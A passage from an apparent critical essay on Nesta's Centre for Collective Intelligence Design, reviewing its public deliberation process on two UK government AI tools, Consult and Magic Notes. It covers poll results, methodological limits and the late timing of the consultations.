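Whether a flood map gets built depends on money, politics and staff, and it would be unreasonable to blame a worksheet because a ministry ignored the results. A defender of toolkits could therefore say that this is the wrong test, since a card deck is meant to start a discussion. But Peach and colleagues offer to help readers "design and deliver" a project, which is a bigger promise. The smaller claim, that the tools lead to a good discussion, also needs evidence. A trial could give some teams the canvas and others a blank sheet, then have judges who don't know which teams used the canvas compare the plans for overlooked risks and missing groups of people. That would be cheap to run and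 wouldn't require waiting years for a policy to change.

### What the Centre has done since

Nesta now calls the Centre an "enterprise incubated by Nesta", and much of the Centre's recent work uses a digital platform called Zeitgeist. People use it to watch short videos, answer polls and discuss what they have seen, around a table with tablets or by video call. Nesta has used the platform on subjects from climate adaptation to AI.

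The AI work is the most thoroughly reported. With the UK government's Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the public sector, the Centre developed a procedure for asking the public about one specific tool at a time. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* sets out the steps:

1. An independent expert reviews the tool against a standard list of risks, and the Centre makes videos from the findings.
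2. Small groups go through a session in five parts: an introduction and opening poll; AI in general; the public service and the tool; the tool's risks, benefits and possible safeguards; and a closing poll.
3. The Centre combines the votes with an analysis of the discussions. It publishes a short "label" for public bodies and a full report, in which the developer responds.

A session lasts about three and a half hours. The first pilot, in May and June 2025, assessed Consult, the Incubator's tool for sorting responses to government consultations into themes. It involved 144 people in 18 groups, as Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports. The second, in September and October, assessed Magic Notes, which records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to check. It had 137 participants in 18 sessions: 101 members of the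 public and 36 people receiving social care, according to Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*

| Share of the public who… | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| felt positive about its use | 60% | 83% |
| valued its benefits | 71% | 87% |
| were comfortable with the risk | 42% | 72% |
| thought the benefits outweighed the risks | 45% | 74% |
| thought it would benefit the service | 67% | 86% |

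Participants wanted people to keep checking the output of both tools. For Magic Notes, 89% chose human oversight as one of the most important safeguards, and several groups worried that overworked social workers would stop reading the summaries closely. Among people receiving care, 75% were positive. Nesta found no statistically significant difference between them and the general public, but with 36 people, a gap would have had to be roughly 15 percentage points to be significant. In the discussions, people receiving care talked more than the general public did about errors in the notes social workers already write, and asked to help test the tool.

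Trust in the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the Consult sessions and from 46% to 58% during the Magic Notes sessions. The Centre measured trust again on the same day, with no comparison group, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The developer and an AI expert had reviewed the scripts for the Consult videos for accuracy and balance. Peach has presented the process as a way of "helping people to overcome initial concerns", but a public body deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know when those concerns are justified.

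Timing limited what participants could influence, because more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes. Several groups said the discussion should have come first. In Nesta's own polling, 77% of UK adults said it was important or essential to consult the public before an AI tool is introduced in social care. Beam, the company behind Magic Notes, welcomed all the recommendations but said it was already working on many of them. The Incubator accepted the recommendations on Consult and planned to have experts try to manipulate the tool, a risk that still concerned more than three-quarters of participants. Neither response shows that the public reversed a decision.

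Nesta doesn't describe this process as an application of the playbook, though both bring together people, information and technology. Playbook users choose a purpose and pick from 36 activities, so two teams may end up with designs that have little in common. By contrast, the AI process uses the same general videos and main questions each time, so Consult and Magic Notes can be compared, with some caution. The Magic Notes participants started out more trusting, which may account for part of the gap.

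The drawback of a fixed procedure is that somebody has already framed the problem. Some people in the Consult sessions asked why the government was automating its consultations instead of looking for better ways to find out what the public thinks. A team using the playbook could have started with that question.
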